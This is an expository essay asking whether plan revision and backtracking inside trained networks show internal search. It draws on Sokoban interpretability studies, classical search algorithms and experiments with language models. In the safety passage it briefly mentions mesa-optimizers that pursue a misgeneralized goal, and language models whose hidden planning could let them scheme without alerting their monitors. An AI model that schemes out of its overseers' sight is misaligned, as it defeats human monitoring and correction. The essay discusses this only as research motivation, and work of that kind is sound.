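# Plan revision and backtracking as a test for search inside neural networks

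## What search, propagation and plan revision mean

Some neural networks trained on puzzles form a plan before they make a move. The plan is in their activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. A few of these networks later replace part of the plan. Several researchers interpret this revision as a sign of search, in which the network tries one possibility and, when that fails, tries another. Whether this inference is sound depends partly on the definition of search, and researchers have used more than one.

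Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a grid onto target squares but cannot pull them. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) analysed a network that had learned the game by trial and error. On one level, they traced a route growing backwards from a target towards a box. The route ran upwards, turned at one wall and ran into another. The part leading into the second wall then faded, and a different branch became active further back along the route. This branch joined a second route growing out from the box, forming a correct solution.

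A network that changes its route resembles a person in a maze, but the change may not show that the network was searching. Another network that only lengthens its route and never takes anything back may be doing something less than search, such as passing information from square to square until the pieces meet. Some authors infer search directly from revision. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, observed a language model's favoured answer change during its internal computation and described the process as a structured search.

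### Plans as sets of commitments

A partial plan is the set of steps a system has committed to so far, which do not yet reach the goal. S(t) is the set of commitments in the plan after t steps of computation. In Sokoban, a commitment might be "the next box to leave this square will go right".

Extension is monotone if S(t) is contained in S(t+1) at every step, so the plan can gain commitments but never lose one. Revision means that something in S(t) is missing from S(t+1). For example, a plan that grows from {a} to {a, b} to {a, b, c} has been monotone so far. If the next set is {a, d}, the plan has been revised, because b and c are gone. Replacing "right" with "down" on the same square is also revision, because the old commitment has left the set.

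Backtracking is revision in which a detected failure leads to work resuming on an alternative at an earlier choice point. In the example, the step from {a, b, c} to {a, d} is backtracking only if c led to a dead end, the dead end caused the removal, and d was another way to continue from a. The sets alone are not enough to establish this. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) placed a new wall across an obvious route in the middle of a Sokoban game and saw the network's plan change. This is revision but not necessarily backtracking, because the old route worked until the board changed, and the network may simply have planned a new route from the changed board.

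A step drops out of the agent's plan once it has been carried out, so a fair comparison looks at the computation between two moves or counts completed steps as kept. A harder problem is that activations come in degrees. Two routes may both be weakly active at first, and one may then grow until it suppresses the other. This is revision if both routes were commitments, but if they were only candidates, the network has chosen between them without revising anything. Defining S(t) as every activation above some threshold therefore partly determines whether such a case counts as revision.

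Propagation is the usual rival explanation to search. It consists of repeated local updates that spread information through a structure, usually until nothing changes. In a maze, for example, an algorithm can mark the target square, then repeatedly mark every open square that touches a marked one until every reachable open square is marked. This final state is a fixed point, meaning that the update leaves it unchanged. The set of marks only grows in this example, but local updates can also remove marks. In the Sokoban example, the loss of the blocked route itself spread from square to square.

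### Search, planning and optimization

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of the same network, distinguishes plans from search. It defines a plan as a sequence of actions that an agent intends to take, and a search algorithm as one that considers many plans, evaluates them by their predicted outcomes and picks the best. A network can have a plan without search if, for instance, it has memorised one route for each level and follows it without comparing alternatives. The study reported conclusive evidence from inside the network for a plan, but very little for search.

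Bush and colleagues define planning instead. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The usual definitions in reinforcement learning (training by reward) assume an explicit world model, which is a separate component that simulates the game, and they wanted a definition that would fit a network without one. Their three conditions do not specify how many plans the agent has to compare, although they add in an appendix that it should reach its plan by evaluating different possible ones. The conditions also require the plan to affect behaviour, which the definition of search does not.

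The third definition comes from AI safety. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of outputs, plans or the like for elements that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on the algorithm a system runs, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer. It keeps water in a bottle very well, but it doesn't search for ways to do so; the person who designed it did the optimizing. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer.

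This definition is the narrowest of the three because it requires an explicit objective, and it is hard to apply. The Sokoban network tends to choose short routes because they finish growing first, and it stores no quantity that represents length. Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless called it a mesa-optimizer in 2025, because the activations that hold its plan also behave somewhat like a value function, a score for how good an action is.

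None of the three definitions mentions backtracking. Hubinger and colleagues even count ordinary learning algorithms as optimizers, and gradient descent, the standard one, adjusts a single set of parameters little by little without returning to an earlier choice point. The 2025 Sokoban paper lists four components that a search algorithm needs:

- a representation of states
- a transition model, which gives the states that each action leads to
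- a heuristic for deciding which states to explore next
- a value function for choosing among plans at the end

Backtracking is absent from the list, although the same paper reports a form of it in the network.

Bush and colleagues use revision as evidence that the agent evaluates its plans, looking for cases in which it avoids or improves bad ones. This seems the right role for revision. An evaluation that finds a fault may lead to a revision, but an agent that approves its first plan has still evaluated it, even though it revises nothing.

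Definitions made for language models follow the same pattern. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if it has an internal representation of a future word that causes it both to produce that word and to write earlier words that lead up to it. For example, a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an" rather than "a". The paper calls this preparation backward planning. "Backward" here means working from the goal to the start, as it does in the backward search by which the Sokoban network extends a route from a target towards a box. Neither use of the word implies backtracking, since work in that direction can be entirely monotone.

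### Two claims in one test

The idea that revision can serve as a test for search contains two claims. One is that search requires revision. If this is true, a researcher who finds that a network's plan only ever grows (monotone extension) can rule search out. A single system that compares candidates and selects among them while S(t) only grows would refute this claim.

The other claim is that revision never happens without search. If this is true, seeing a network drop a commitment is sufficient evidence that it searches. Refuting the claim requires a system that drops commitments without considering and evaluating alternatives.

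Backtracking is only one kind of revision, so the claim that search always involves backtracking is harder to defend than the claim that search always involves revision. For the same reason, it is easier to defend the claim that backtracking always involves search than the claim that revision always does. How much easier depends on what "considering several candidates" means. If a system can consider candidates one after another, discarding each when it fails, then backtracking is close to search by definition. If the system must score candidates against each other, then following a simple rule such as "at a wall, erase the last stretch and turn" would not count as search.

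Both claims could be false and revision could still be worth looking for. In terms of probability, an observed revision multiplies the odds that a network searches by the ratio

P(revision | search) / P(revision | no search).

As a made-up example, if nine in ten networks that search revised their plans, and three in ten other networks did too, seeing a network revise its plan would triple the odds that it searches. This would not prove it, and if the two rates were equal, the odds would not change.

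Alignment researchers care whether a network searches because a searching network might pursue the wrong goal effectively in unfamiliar situations. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and training does not distinguish between the two. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, an agent that searches for ways to reach red things will competently pursue those objects instead of the doors. For language models, Hanna and Ameisen note that planning that never appears in a model's written reasoning could let it scheme without alerting the people who monitor it.

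Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they are assuming search gives a system enough structure to have coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. A reliable test for search would therefore answer only part of the safety question.

### Layers, ticks and readouts

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes new numbers on. Many networks run each layer once per input. A recurrent network runs the same layers repeatedly, feeding its own state back in, and each pass is called a tick. The Sokoban network has three layers and runs three ticks before each move, which makes nine layers of computation between seeing the board and acting. A transformer, the design behind most language models, usually has no ticks, so the t in S(t) counts layers instead.

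Activations do not come with labels, so researchers need a readout, a method of decoding a plan or answer from them. A common one is the linear probe. For each square of the board, Bush and colleagues took the 32 activations that a layer holds for that square, written as a vector g, and computed five scores,

l_k = w_k · g,

one each for up, down, left, right and never. The highest score gives the probe's prediction of which way a box will next leave the square, if one ever does. The weights w_k come from training on recorded games, where the researchers can look up what happened later. With only 160 weights the probe has little room to solve the puzzle by itself, and as a check they trained similar probes on the raw board, which did much worse. Drawn as arrows over the whole board, the predictions form the decoded plan.

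Researchers can also study transformers with the logit lens. A language model ends by multiplying its last internal state by an unembedding matrix, which turns the state into a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the states of earlier layers. *What do your logits know?* (2026) explains that this shows what the model would answer if later layers added nothing. The result is a series of provisional answers, which are vague in the early layers and usually definite by the end.

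Such a series can easily look like revision. Suppose the scores for three answers correspond to probabilities of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 at one layer and 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10 a few layers later. The top answer has changed, but the model probably never settled on the first one. The apparent change may also come from the readout. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that in two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the logit lens often returned the input token itself as its top prediction in more than half of the layers. When the real answer replaces that token at a later layer, the model has not withdrawn an earlier answer.

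### Why a decodable plan may go unused

Even an accurate readout shows only that information is present. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its outputs far in advance, yet the task requires no planning. Information may also be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later step. In an experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74 percent of trials where the model had answered incorrectly, compared with about 2 percent by chance.

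Activations can also affect a network's output when probes can read little from them, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a network has no plan. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined networks that count objects in images. In the middle layers, the activations corresponding to the objects affected the final count, although probes could read little about the count from them. In the last layers, probes could read the count well from the same places, but changing the activations there had no effect on the answer.

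To find out what a network uses, researchers use causal interventions, which means they change activations or weights and observe what changes downstream. Ablation is an intervention that removes part of the computation, for example by setting an activation to zero. But the activation may never take that value in normal operation, so the damage may occur because later layers receive an unusual input. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) discusses gentler replacements, such as the activation's average or its value on some other input.

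Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. Suppose two mazes differ only in whether the left corridor is open. If copying a few activations from the open-maze run into the blocked-maze run makes the network go left, those activations were sufficient to produce that choice. Copying in the other direction tests whether they were necessary, and *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) warns that the two results are not interchangeable. A network may hold several copies of the same plan, so an ablation that has no effect does not prove that the plan was unused. Patching one copy can be enough to change the decision even when ablating any single copy changes nothing, a dissociation that *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) derives mathematically.

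Readouts and interventions work best together. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) uses both to test whether a model is planning for a future word. An internal feature must point to that word under the logit lens, and suppressing the feature early on must change the next word, alter something in between and remove the future word from the text. When the small model Gemma-2-2B completed a rhyme with "habit", features pointing to "habit" mattered only just before it wrote the word, so Nainani and colleagues concluded that the model had improvised.

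A test for backtracking also has to intervene on the supposed cause of the revision. If a signal at the wall makes the network drop a route, then cancelling the signal should leave the route in place. In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues forced the negative activations around the wall to be positive, and the network kept its bad route and tried to continue straight through the wall. This is good evidence that the negative activations normally cause the network to drop the route. Showing that the network had also compared plans would require finding the candidate plans and the mechanism that ranks them.

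## Classical algorithms that do and do not take steps back

Researchers can read a classical algorithm's steps from its code, but they have to infer a trained network's steps from its activations. Classical algorithms are therefore good for testing the claims that search requires revision and that revision requires search. Simple, well-known algorithms contradict both claims, although the case against the second depends more on definitions.

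### One maze, four algorithms

The maze below has ten cells. A hallway cell, H, connects the start to a junction, J. The left corridor dead-ends after three cells, and the right corridor reaches the goal at its fourth cell.

```
L3 - L2 - L1 - J - R1 - R2 - R3 - goal
               |
               H
               |
             start
```

Depth-first search extends a single route for as long as it can. When the last cell has no unvisited neighbour, the algorithm removes that cell and looks for an unvisited neighbour of the cell before it. Breadth-first search extends all routes at once. At each step it adds every unvisited neighbour of the cells it added last and records which cell each new one came from. Dead-end filling closes any open cell, except the start and the goal, that has only one open neighbour. The fourth algorithm starts at the goal and works outwards, numbering each cell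 with its distance from the goal.

| Step | Depth-first search, left first | Breadth-first search | Dead-end filling | Backward wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | adds H | adds H | closes L3 | R3 = 1 |
| 2 | adds J | adds J | closes L2 | R2 = 2 |
| 3 | adds L1 | adds L1, R1 | closes L1 | R1 = 3 |
| 4 | adds L2 | adds L2, R2 | | J = 4 |
| 5 | adds L3 | adds L3, R3 | | H = 5, L1 = 5 |
| 6 | drops L3 | adds goal | | start = 6, L2 = 6 |
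| 7 | drops L2 | | | L3 = 7 |
| 8 | drops L1 | | | |
| 9–12 | adds R1, R2, R3, goal | | | |

Depth-first search makes nine extensions and three retractions. Its return to J is backtracking in the full sense, because the dead end at L3 caused it to drop the left corridor, and R1 was an alternative at an earlier choice point. Breadth-first search adds the same nine cells but retracts nothing, and it reaches the goal at step 6. Following its records back from the goal gives the route.

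Dead-end filling erases the left corridor in three steps, then stops because every cell still open, apart from the start and the goal, has two open neighbours. These open cells form the route. In a maze with loops, the method would leave the loops open, and choosing between the ways around them would require another method.

The wave reaches the start in six steps and the last cell in seven, and then nothing changes. An agent can then walk to the goal by always moving to the neighbour with the lowest number. At J, R1 has a 3 and L1 has a 5, so the agent turns right.

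### Search that never takes anything back

Breadth-first search fits the definition of search as considering several candidates, evaluating them and selecting one. From step 3 to step 5 it holds two candidate routes, one in each corridor. It checks whether either has reached the goal, and at step 6 it selects the one that has. Because it only adds cells, it is a counterexample to the claim that search requires revision.

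The algorithm abandons the left route because it leads nowhere after step 5, but this is not a revision, since the route was only a candidate and the algorithm had not committed to it. A defender of the claim could still count it as one, but then every selection would include a revision, and the claim would be true by definition.

Textbooks have long treated undoing a step as optional. In *Principles of artificial intelligence*, Nilsson (1980) distinguished irrevocable from tentative control in production systems. A production system has a database describing the current situation, rules that change it, and a control strategy that picks the next rule. The lecture notes *AI Production Systems* explain that under irrevocable control, the system applies a rule and cannot reconsider it, while under tentative control, it can return later to the same point and apply a different rule.

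The notes list two tentative strategies, backtracking and graph search, which includes breadth-first search. Backtracking keeps a system's options open by undoing steps, while graph search does so by storing the alternatives. They differ mainly in how much memory they need. If every position in a puzzle allowed two moves to new positions, breadth-first search would have to store more than a million positions at a depth of 20, while depth-first search with backtracking could store just one route of 20 moves. A system with little memory therefore has a good reason to backtrack, but search does not require it.

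Irrevocable control can also involve revision. The example in the notes is hill climbing, where a system always moves to a better neighbouring state. Suppose a program has to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. It starts with one queen in each column and repeatedly makes the single move that most reduces the number of attacking pairs. The program searches by comparing alternative moves, and it revises earlier placements, but it never backtracks because it keeps no record of earlier choice points.

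An algorithm that can backtrack may not need to. If depth-first search tries the right corridor first, it solves the maze with six extensions and no retractions, using the same code. Bertram, Bhavnani and colleagues (2026), in *G-RRM*, produced this effect in Sudoku by having a neural network rank the digits for each empty cell and an ordinary backtracking solver try them in that order. The network's first choices were completely correct on 91.1 percent of the standard 9×9 puzzles. With its ranking, the solver's median number of dead ends per puzzle fell from 2,865 to zero. On the puzzles where the network was wrong, the solver was not significantly faster, and the largest number of dead ends on any puzzle rose from 192,185 to 555,689.

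On a typical puzzle, the guided solver would add digits without ever removing one. Its ability to backtrack would be visible only on puzzles where the network's first guess was wrong. The same could be true of a trained network, so a test for backtracking has to include problems on which the obvious first plan fails.

### Problems that need no undoing

For some problems, no sensible order of steps ever leads to a dead end. The lecture notes *Commutative Production Systems* give three conditions under which irrevocable control always suffices:

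- applying one rule never makes another applicable rule inapplicable
- once the database satisfies the goal, further rules leave it satisfied
- the order in which the system applies a set of rules does not affect the result

Marking every cell reachable from the goal meets all three conditions, because marking one cell never prevents marking another. Joining short path segments into longer ones, as some transformers do, is similar as long as the segments remain available.

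A rewriting game in the same notes breaks the first condition. It starts with the letters C, B and Z, and the goal is to have only Ms. C can become D and L, or it can become B and M. B becomes two Ms, and Z becomes two Bs and an M. Turning C into D and L makes the goal unreachable, because no rule rewrites D or L and the C needed for the other rule is gone. A system that makes this choice has to undo it or return to a stored copy of the earlier letters.

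Eugene Freuder's *A Sufficient Condition for Backtrack-Free Search* (1982) gives a condition under which a solver can avoid backtracking on problems where it must give each of several variables a value without violating any constraint. The condition depends on a quantity he called width. For a given ordering of the variables, the width is the largest number of earlier variables that share a constraint with any single variable. The width of the problem, w, is the smallest width of any ordering.

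Freuder's theorem gives two conditions that together let a solver avoid backtracking. First, the solver assigns variables in an order where at most w earlier variables constrain each new one. Second, any compatible values for up to w variables leave at least one suitable value for any further variable. When the solver reaches a new variable, the earlier values that constrain it are already compatible, so the second condition guarantees a value that fits them all.

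A tree-shaped problem has width 1, because each variable after the first shares a constraint with only one earlier variable. A search that assigns variables in this order never needs to backtrack if every remaining value has a compatible value at each neighbouring variable. Local propagation can achieve this by deleting values that have no compatible value at some neighbour. If it deletes every value of some variable, the problem has no solution.

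For example, suppose builders have four days for four jobs that each take a day. They must dig before they pour the foundations, and pour before they put up walls or lay pipes. The last two jobs can happen on the same day. A solver that simply picked days might put digging on day 3 and pouring on day 4, find no day left for the walls, and have to go back.

Propagation prevents this. Digging cannot happen on day 4, because pouring has to follow it. Pouring cannot happen on day 1 or day 4, which leaves days 2 and 3. The walls and pipes then need day 3 or 4, and digging needs day 1 or 2. A solver can now assign days in the order digging, pouring, walls, pipes, giving each task any remaining day after the tasks it depends on, without ever getting stuck. Even if it digs on day 2, the latest possible day, it can still pour on day 3 and do the walls and pipes on day 4.

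This does not work for every problem structure. Suppose three regions all border one another and neighbouring regions must have different colours, but only two colours are available. Whichever colour a region takes, each neighbour still has a compatible colour, so this kind of propagation deletes nothing, even though no solution exists. The width is 2, so Freuder's condition would require every compatible pair of colours to leave a colour for the remaining region.

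Freuder's theorem is weaker evidence against the first claim than breadth-first search is. Although Freuder called the process search, after propagation the solver can take the first value that fits without comparing anything. The theorem does show that the need to backtrack depends on what a system has done beforehand. A network could therefore solve puzzles that look difficult by propagating constraints first and then extending a plan without backtracking.

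### Revision by local updates

The other claim is that revision never happens without search. A common method for finding shortest paths seems to contradict it. Take three towns, S, A and B, with a road of cost 5 from S to A, a road of cost 1 from S to B, and a road of cost 1 from B to A. Each town v stores its best known distance from S, d(v), and its predecessor, the town before it on that route. For a road from u to v with cost c, the rule is:

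if d(u) + c < d(v), set d(v) to d(u) + c and make u the predecessor of v.

This update is called relaxation. At first d(S) is 0 and the other distances are infinite. Relaxing the two roads out of S sets A's distance to 5 and B's to 1, both with S as predecessor. The route to A through B has length 1 + 1 = 2, which is less than 5, so relaxing the road from B to A lowers A's distance to 2 and changes its predecessor from S to B. The stored route to A changes from S–A to S–B–A.

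This is revision, because one stored step has replaced another. It is not backtracking, because the direct road was always open and the method never returned to an earlier choice point. Relaxation is also a typical case of propagation, since each update used only the numbers at two neighbouring towns and the length of the road between them.

Relaxation does compare two costs, however, so someone could call it a small search over ways to reach A. This is hard to rule out because search and propagation overlap. The backward wave in the maze is breadth-first search run from the other end, adding one layer of cells per step. An agent that follows the wave's numbers chooses R1 over L1 by comparing 3 with 5. Whether this amounts to considering two plans depends on whether a number that summarises the best route counts as a plan. Teachers do not always separate search from propagation either. *Artificial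 Intelligence 1*, a set of lecture notes by Kohlhase (2023), presents constraint propagation as one of the techniques of search-based AI.

Dead-end filling avoids this objection, since it only counts open neighbours and doesn't compare costs or routes. But the cells it closes were never part of a plan, so it probably doesn't revise anything. Forgetting is the simplest counterexample to the claim that revision implies search. If a network stores a planned step as an activation that fades over time, the step will eventually drop out of the plan, even if the network computes no alternative and evaluates nothing. Revision alone is therefore not sufficient evidence of search. Backtracking is better evidence, because it involves a failure and a return to a choice point, and forgetting involves neither.

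Whether the relaxation example involves a revision also depends on what counts as a commitment. Dijkstra's algorithm uses the same update but treats each distance as provisional until no shorter route is possible, and then settles it. With the same three towns, it settles B at 1 first, and A's distance drops to 2 before A is settled. That change is a revision if every stored distance counts as a commitment, but not if only settled distances do.

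### Growing and shrinking descriptions

Whether an algorithm is monotone depends on how one describes it. Let D(t) be the set of candidates that remain after t steps, and let E(t) be the set of candidates that the algorithm has eliminated. Then

E(t) = D(0) \ D(t),

where the backslash means "without the members of". Whenever D shrinks, E grows by the same members. In the maze, dead-end filling reduces the number of open cells from ten to seven while the number of closed cells grows from zero to three. In the building example, propagation removes possible days, but it also accumulates facts such as "digging is not on day 4".

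In *The Essence of Constraint Propagation* (1999), Krzysztof Apt analysed many propagation algorithms as repeated applications of functions to an ordered set. In his ordering, a smaller set of possible values counts as further along, so deletion is a move forwards, and an algorithm that only deletes is monotone. If each function only moves forwards and preserves the ordering, the process ends at the same fixed point on a finite problem, whatever order the functions run in.

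Even depth-first search has a monotone description. Let V be the set of cells it has visited and X the set of cells it has finished with because they led nowhere. Both sets only grow, but the current route, V \ X, shrinks when the search backtracks. After step 5, the route runs into the left corridor and X is empty. After step 8, X contains L1, L2 and L3, and the route has backtracked to J.

Whether an algorithm revises a plan depends on more than how we describe it. One description usually matters most, because it determines what the system would do if it had to act immediately. An agent following the depth-first route after step 5 would walk into the left corridor, but after step 8 it would not, so the route should be called the plan. Dead-end filling offers no single route to follow after its first step, so closing L3 does not change a plan.

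### What Sokoban's complexity implies

Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, however long it takes. PSPACE-complete problems are the hardest in the class, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve them in polynomial time. This doesn't necessarily mean that a network that plays Sokoban well has to try moves and take them back.

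But the theorem is about algorithms that solve every level of every size, whereas a trained network plays levels of limited size and fails at some of them. If the hardest levels need more than polynomial time, a network whose total computation is polynomial will fail at some of them whether or not it backtracks. The theorem also doesn't require any particular method. Breadth-first search over all arrangements of the player and boxes would solve any solvable level without backtracking, although it might need an enormous amount of memory.

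A stronger version of the argument assumes limited memory. Suppose a system stores only a set of m marks and can add marks but not remove them. Its state can then change at most m times. If m and the time per update both grow polynomially, so does the total running time. If P ≠ PSPACE, as is widely believed, such a system could not solve every level, and a perfect solver with polynomial memory would have to overwrite something.

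However, backtracking requires much more than overwriting. A counter overwrites a digit when it goes from 1 to 2, but it hasn't detected a failure. The argument still applies only to perfect solvers, so it gives no reason to expect backtracking in a network that solves most levels and fails at the rest. Finding out whether the network backtracks requires looking inside it.

### Written-out backtracking against parallel sampling

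Language models can write out their failed attempts, so researchers can measure how much backtracking helps. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared backtracking with parallel sampling, in which a model writes several independent solutions and a checker looks for a correct one.

The experiments used two puzzles, CountDown and hard Sudoku. In CountDown, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. Given 96, 11, 78 and 22 and the target 16, a depth-first program starts with 96 − 78 = 18. Its next four attempts end in 7, 29, 15 and 29, and it goes back after each one. It then tries 22 ÷ 11 = 2, which gives the solution, 18 − 2 = 16. The Sudoku puzzles had only about 20 of the 81 cells filled in.

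Qin and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, with 17 million parameters for CountDown and 38 million for Sudoku. For each puzzle, the backtracking models learned from complete depth-first traces, including the wrong turns, while the direct models learned from only the successful path in each trace. In the test, a backtracking model wrote one trace of up to 4,096 tokens. A direct model wrote n separate solutions, and the puzzle counted as solved if any of them was correct.

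To match the computing budgets, the researchers counted arithmetic operations. In a model with L layers of dimension d, writing n texts of T tokens each costs

n · L · (F·T + d·T(T + 1)/2),

where F is the cost per token of applying one layer's weights. The term with T(T + 1) arises because each token attends to all the earlier ones, and it penalises long texts. For example, one trace of 4,096 tokens and eight solutions of 512 tokens have the same total length, but this term is about eight times as large for the single trace.

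Parallel sampling did better than backtracking at every budget on CountDown, but backtracking did better on Sudoku. With the full 4,096 tokens, the CountDown backtracking model solved 102 of 200 test puzzles (51 percent). The depth-first program that produced its training traces had solved 57 percent of the puzzles it was run on, so the model was close to the limit of what it could learn by imitation. Larger models, with up to 144 million parameters, did no better.

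The direct model had no such limit, because it was not trained on the program's wrong turns, and it solved most puzzles in fewer than ten attempts. When Qin and colleagues left one intermediate step out of the backtracking model's training traces, the resulting model solved 124 of the 200 puzzles, about as many as the direct model. Further training with reinforcement learning raised the original backtracking model's success rate to nearly 70 percent.

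Qin and colleagues attribute the difference between the puzzles largely to depth. A CountDown solution takes three operations, and only 1,152 sequences are possible, so independent attempts have a reasonable chance of succeeding. A hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill. One wrong digit ruins an attempt, and starting again discards the correct digits too.

They tested this by changing the search depth. Joining two CountDown games into one shrank the direct model's advantage and sometimes reversed it. Filling in ten more Sudoku cells shrank the advantage of backtracking for the 38-million-parameter model, but the results for a smaller model were unclear.

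The best amount of backtracking in training examples also varies by task. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, trained language models on solutions with a set number of wrong turns and then applied reinforcement learning. For one model with 3 billion parameters, the results were as follows:

| Task | No backtracks | One | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D (pattern puzzles) | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
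| Countdown | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Sudoku | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |

"Medium" and "high" mean two and three backtracks for Arc 1D and Countdown, and five and ten for Sudoku. The zeros for Sudoku probably reflect unstable training, since two other models scored above 20 percent under the same conditions. The Countdown result does not necessarily contradict the comparison by Qin and colleagues, because Cai and colleagues scored a single answer per puzzle and did not give the models without backtracking extra attempts.

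Parallel sampling with a checker is another example of search without revision. The model only adds to each solution as it writes, and the checker selects among the finished ones. Here the checker is outside the network, so the combined system does the searching. Under the narrower definition, parallel sampling is not backtracking, because no sample is written in response to another's failure. Cai and colleagues describe it as an implicit form of backtracking, but by that standard almost any consideration of alternatives would count, and finding backtracking would tell us little about how a system works.

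All of this concerns written text. A direct model might still test and reject possibilities in its activations before it writes anything, and we cannot tell whether it does by counting correct answers.

### Five questions for a trained network

The classical examples suggest five questions to ask when a network appears to change its plan.

1. **What is the partial plan?** In depth-first search it is the current route, because an agent would follow that route if it had to move. The set of visited cells only ever grows, and someone who took it for the plan would miss the backtracking.

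2. **Was there a commitment?** Breadth-first search held the left corridor as a candidate and never chose it. In a network, researchers can stop the computation early and see whether the network acts on the supposed plan.

3. **Did a detected failure cause the change?** In the relaxation example, the route to A changed because a cheaper one turned up. A fading activation can remove a step for no reason connected with the puzzle. Blocking the suspected failure signal, as Taufeeque and colleagues did in the Sokoban network, helps to tell these cases apart.

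4. **Did work resume at an earlier choice point?** Depth-first search returned to J and kept the two steps before it. A system that starts again from nothing, or jumps to an unrelated solution, has also revised its plan, but it has not backtracked.

5. **Is the failure remembered?** Depth-first search has to record that it has tried the left corridor, or it could turn left again each time it returned to J. Simple backtracking remembers little more than this and can repeat the same mistake many times. Suppose that a value for the first of ten variables rules out every value for the tenth. If the eight variables in between have two possible values each and no constraints, the solver will fail 256 times for the same reason before it changes the first.

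Modern SAT solvers look for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. As Bertram and colleagues explain, such a solver analyses each contradiction and stores a new rule, called a learned clause, that rules out its cause. It can then jump back over several decisions at once. From time to time it also discards all its current choices and starts again, but it keeps the most useful learned clauses, which guide the new attempt.

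## A Sokoban network whose decoded plans change as it thinks

Much of the evidence for plan revision inside networks comes from small recurrent networks that play Sokoban. Linear probes can decode the networks' planned routes as they form, and some of these routes change before the agent has moved. The networks also solve more levels when given extra computation before their first move. Both observations are consistent with search but could occur without it.

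### The game and the network

The levels come from Boxoban, a public collection of puzzles with four boxes and four targets each. The outer squares of every board are walls, which leaves 8×8 squares for play. A player who walks into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. Since the player cannot pull, a box in a corner is stuck, and the level becomes unsolvable unless that corner is a target. A box against a wall can only slide along it. A box in a narrow corridor can cut the player off from the other boxes, so placing one box quickly may make it impossible to place the rest.

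Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network could learn to plan in such games without a built-in planning method. They named their network the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its memory is a grid that matches the board. Each layer updates every square with the same weights, using the numbers at that square and its neighbours. The version that most later studies use, with three layers and three ticks per move, updates its memory as follows:

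s_t = f(f(f(s_{t−1}, i_t), i_t), i_t)

Here f is one tick, i_t is the encoded board before move t, and s_t is the memory after the three ticks. The memory carries over between moves, so the network can keep developing a plan while the agent walks. Most information travels about one square per layer, but the network also feeds a pooled summary of the whole board back to every square.

Training is model-free, meaning the network has no explicit world model. It receives 10 points for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, −1 for pushing one off, and a small penalty for every step. After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99 percent of test levels from the easiest set. A large network without recurrence solved 96 percent, and a network modeled on a classical planning algorithm solved 56 percent.

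Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, arguing that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from limited data and benefit from extra time. To test the last of these, they made the agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, so that it received the same board at each step. This raised its success rate by about 5 percent on medium levels, which a weaker agent had failed to solve in ten attempts. A simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve. The result shows that the DRC's computation during the extra ticks is useful, but does not identify what the network computes.

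### Reading routes from the activations

Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC agent. For each square, their linear probes decoded the direction in which a box will next leave it and the direction from which the agent will next step onto it. In both cases, "never" was a fifth option.

They trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. Most squares have the label "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would have high accuracy. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score,

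F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

which they averaged over the five possible answers. For a given answer, precision P is the share of the probe's predictions that are right, and recall R is the share of the true cases that it finds.

The probes did barely better when they read the activations for the surrounding 3×3 patch instead of just the square, although a larger patch considerably helped the comparison probes that read the raw board. This suggests that the network stores its plan for a square at the corresponding place in its memory. The decoded arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, but they contained mistakes, more often in the agent's path than in the box routes. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network plans the box routes first and adds the agent's movements where needed.

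To see how plans develop, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 games, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. The F1 scores for both concepts rose over these ticks. They interpret the scores as a measure of plan quality, but the labels record what the agent later did, which may not have been best. The scores would also rise if the network settled on a bad route and then followed it.

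### Routes replaced and boxes reassigned

The evidence for revision comes from individual levels. In one, the decoded plan after the first tick sent a box down a corridor and then right to a target. This short route could not work because the agent would have to stand to the left of the box to push it right, and the box would block the way there. The box would also cut the agent off from another box and target. Over the following ticks, the decoded plan changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor.

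In another level, the decoded plan followed the shortest route after the first tick and a longer one after the second. The agent does not move until after the third tick, so the board had not changed and the revision must have come from the network's own computation. In other levels, by contrast, Bush and colleagues changed the board by adding a wall in the middle of a game.

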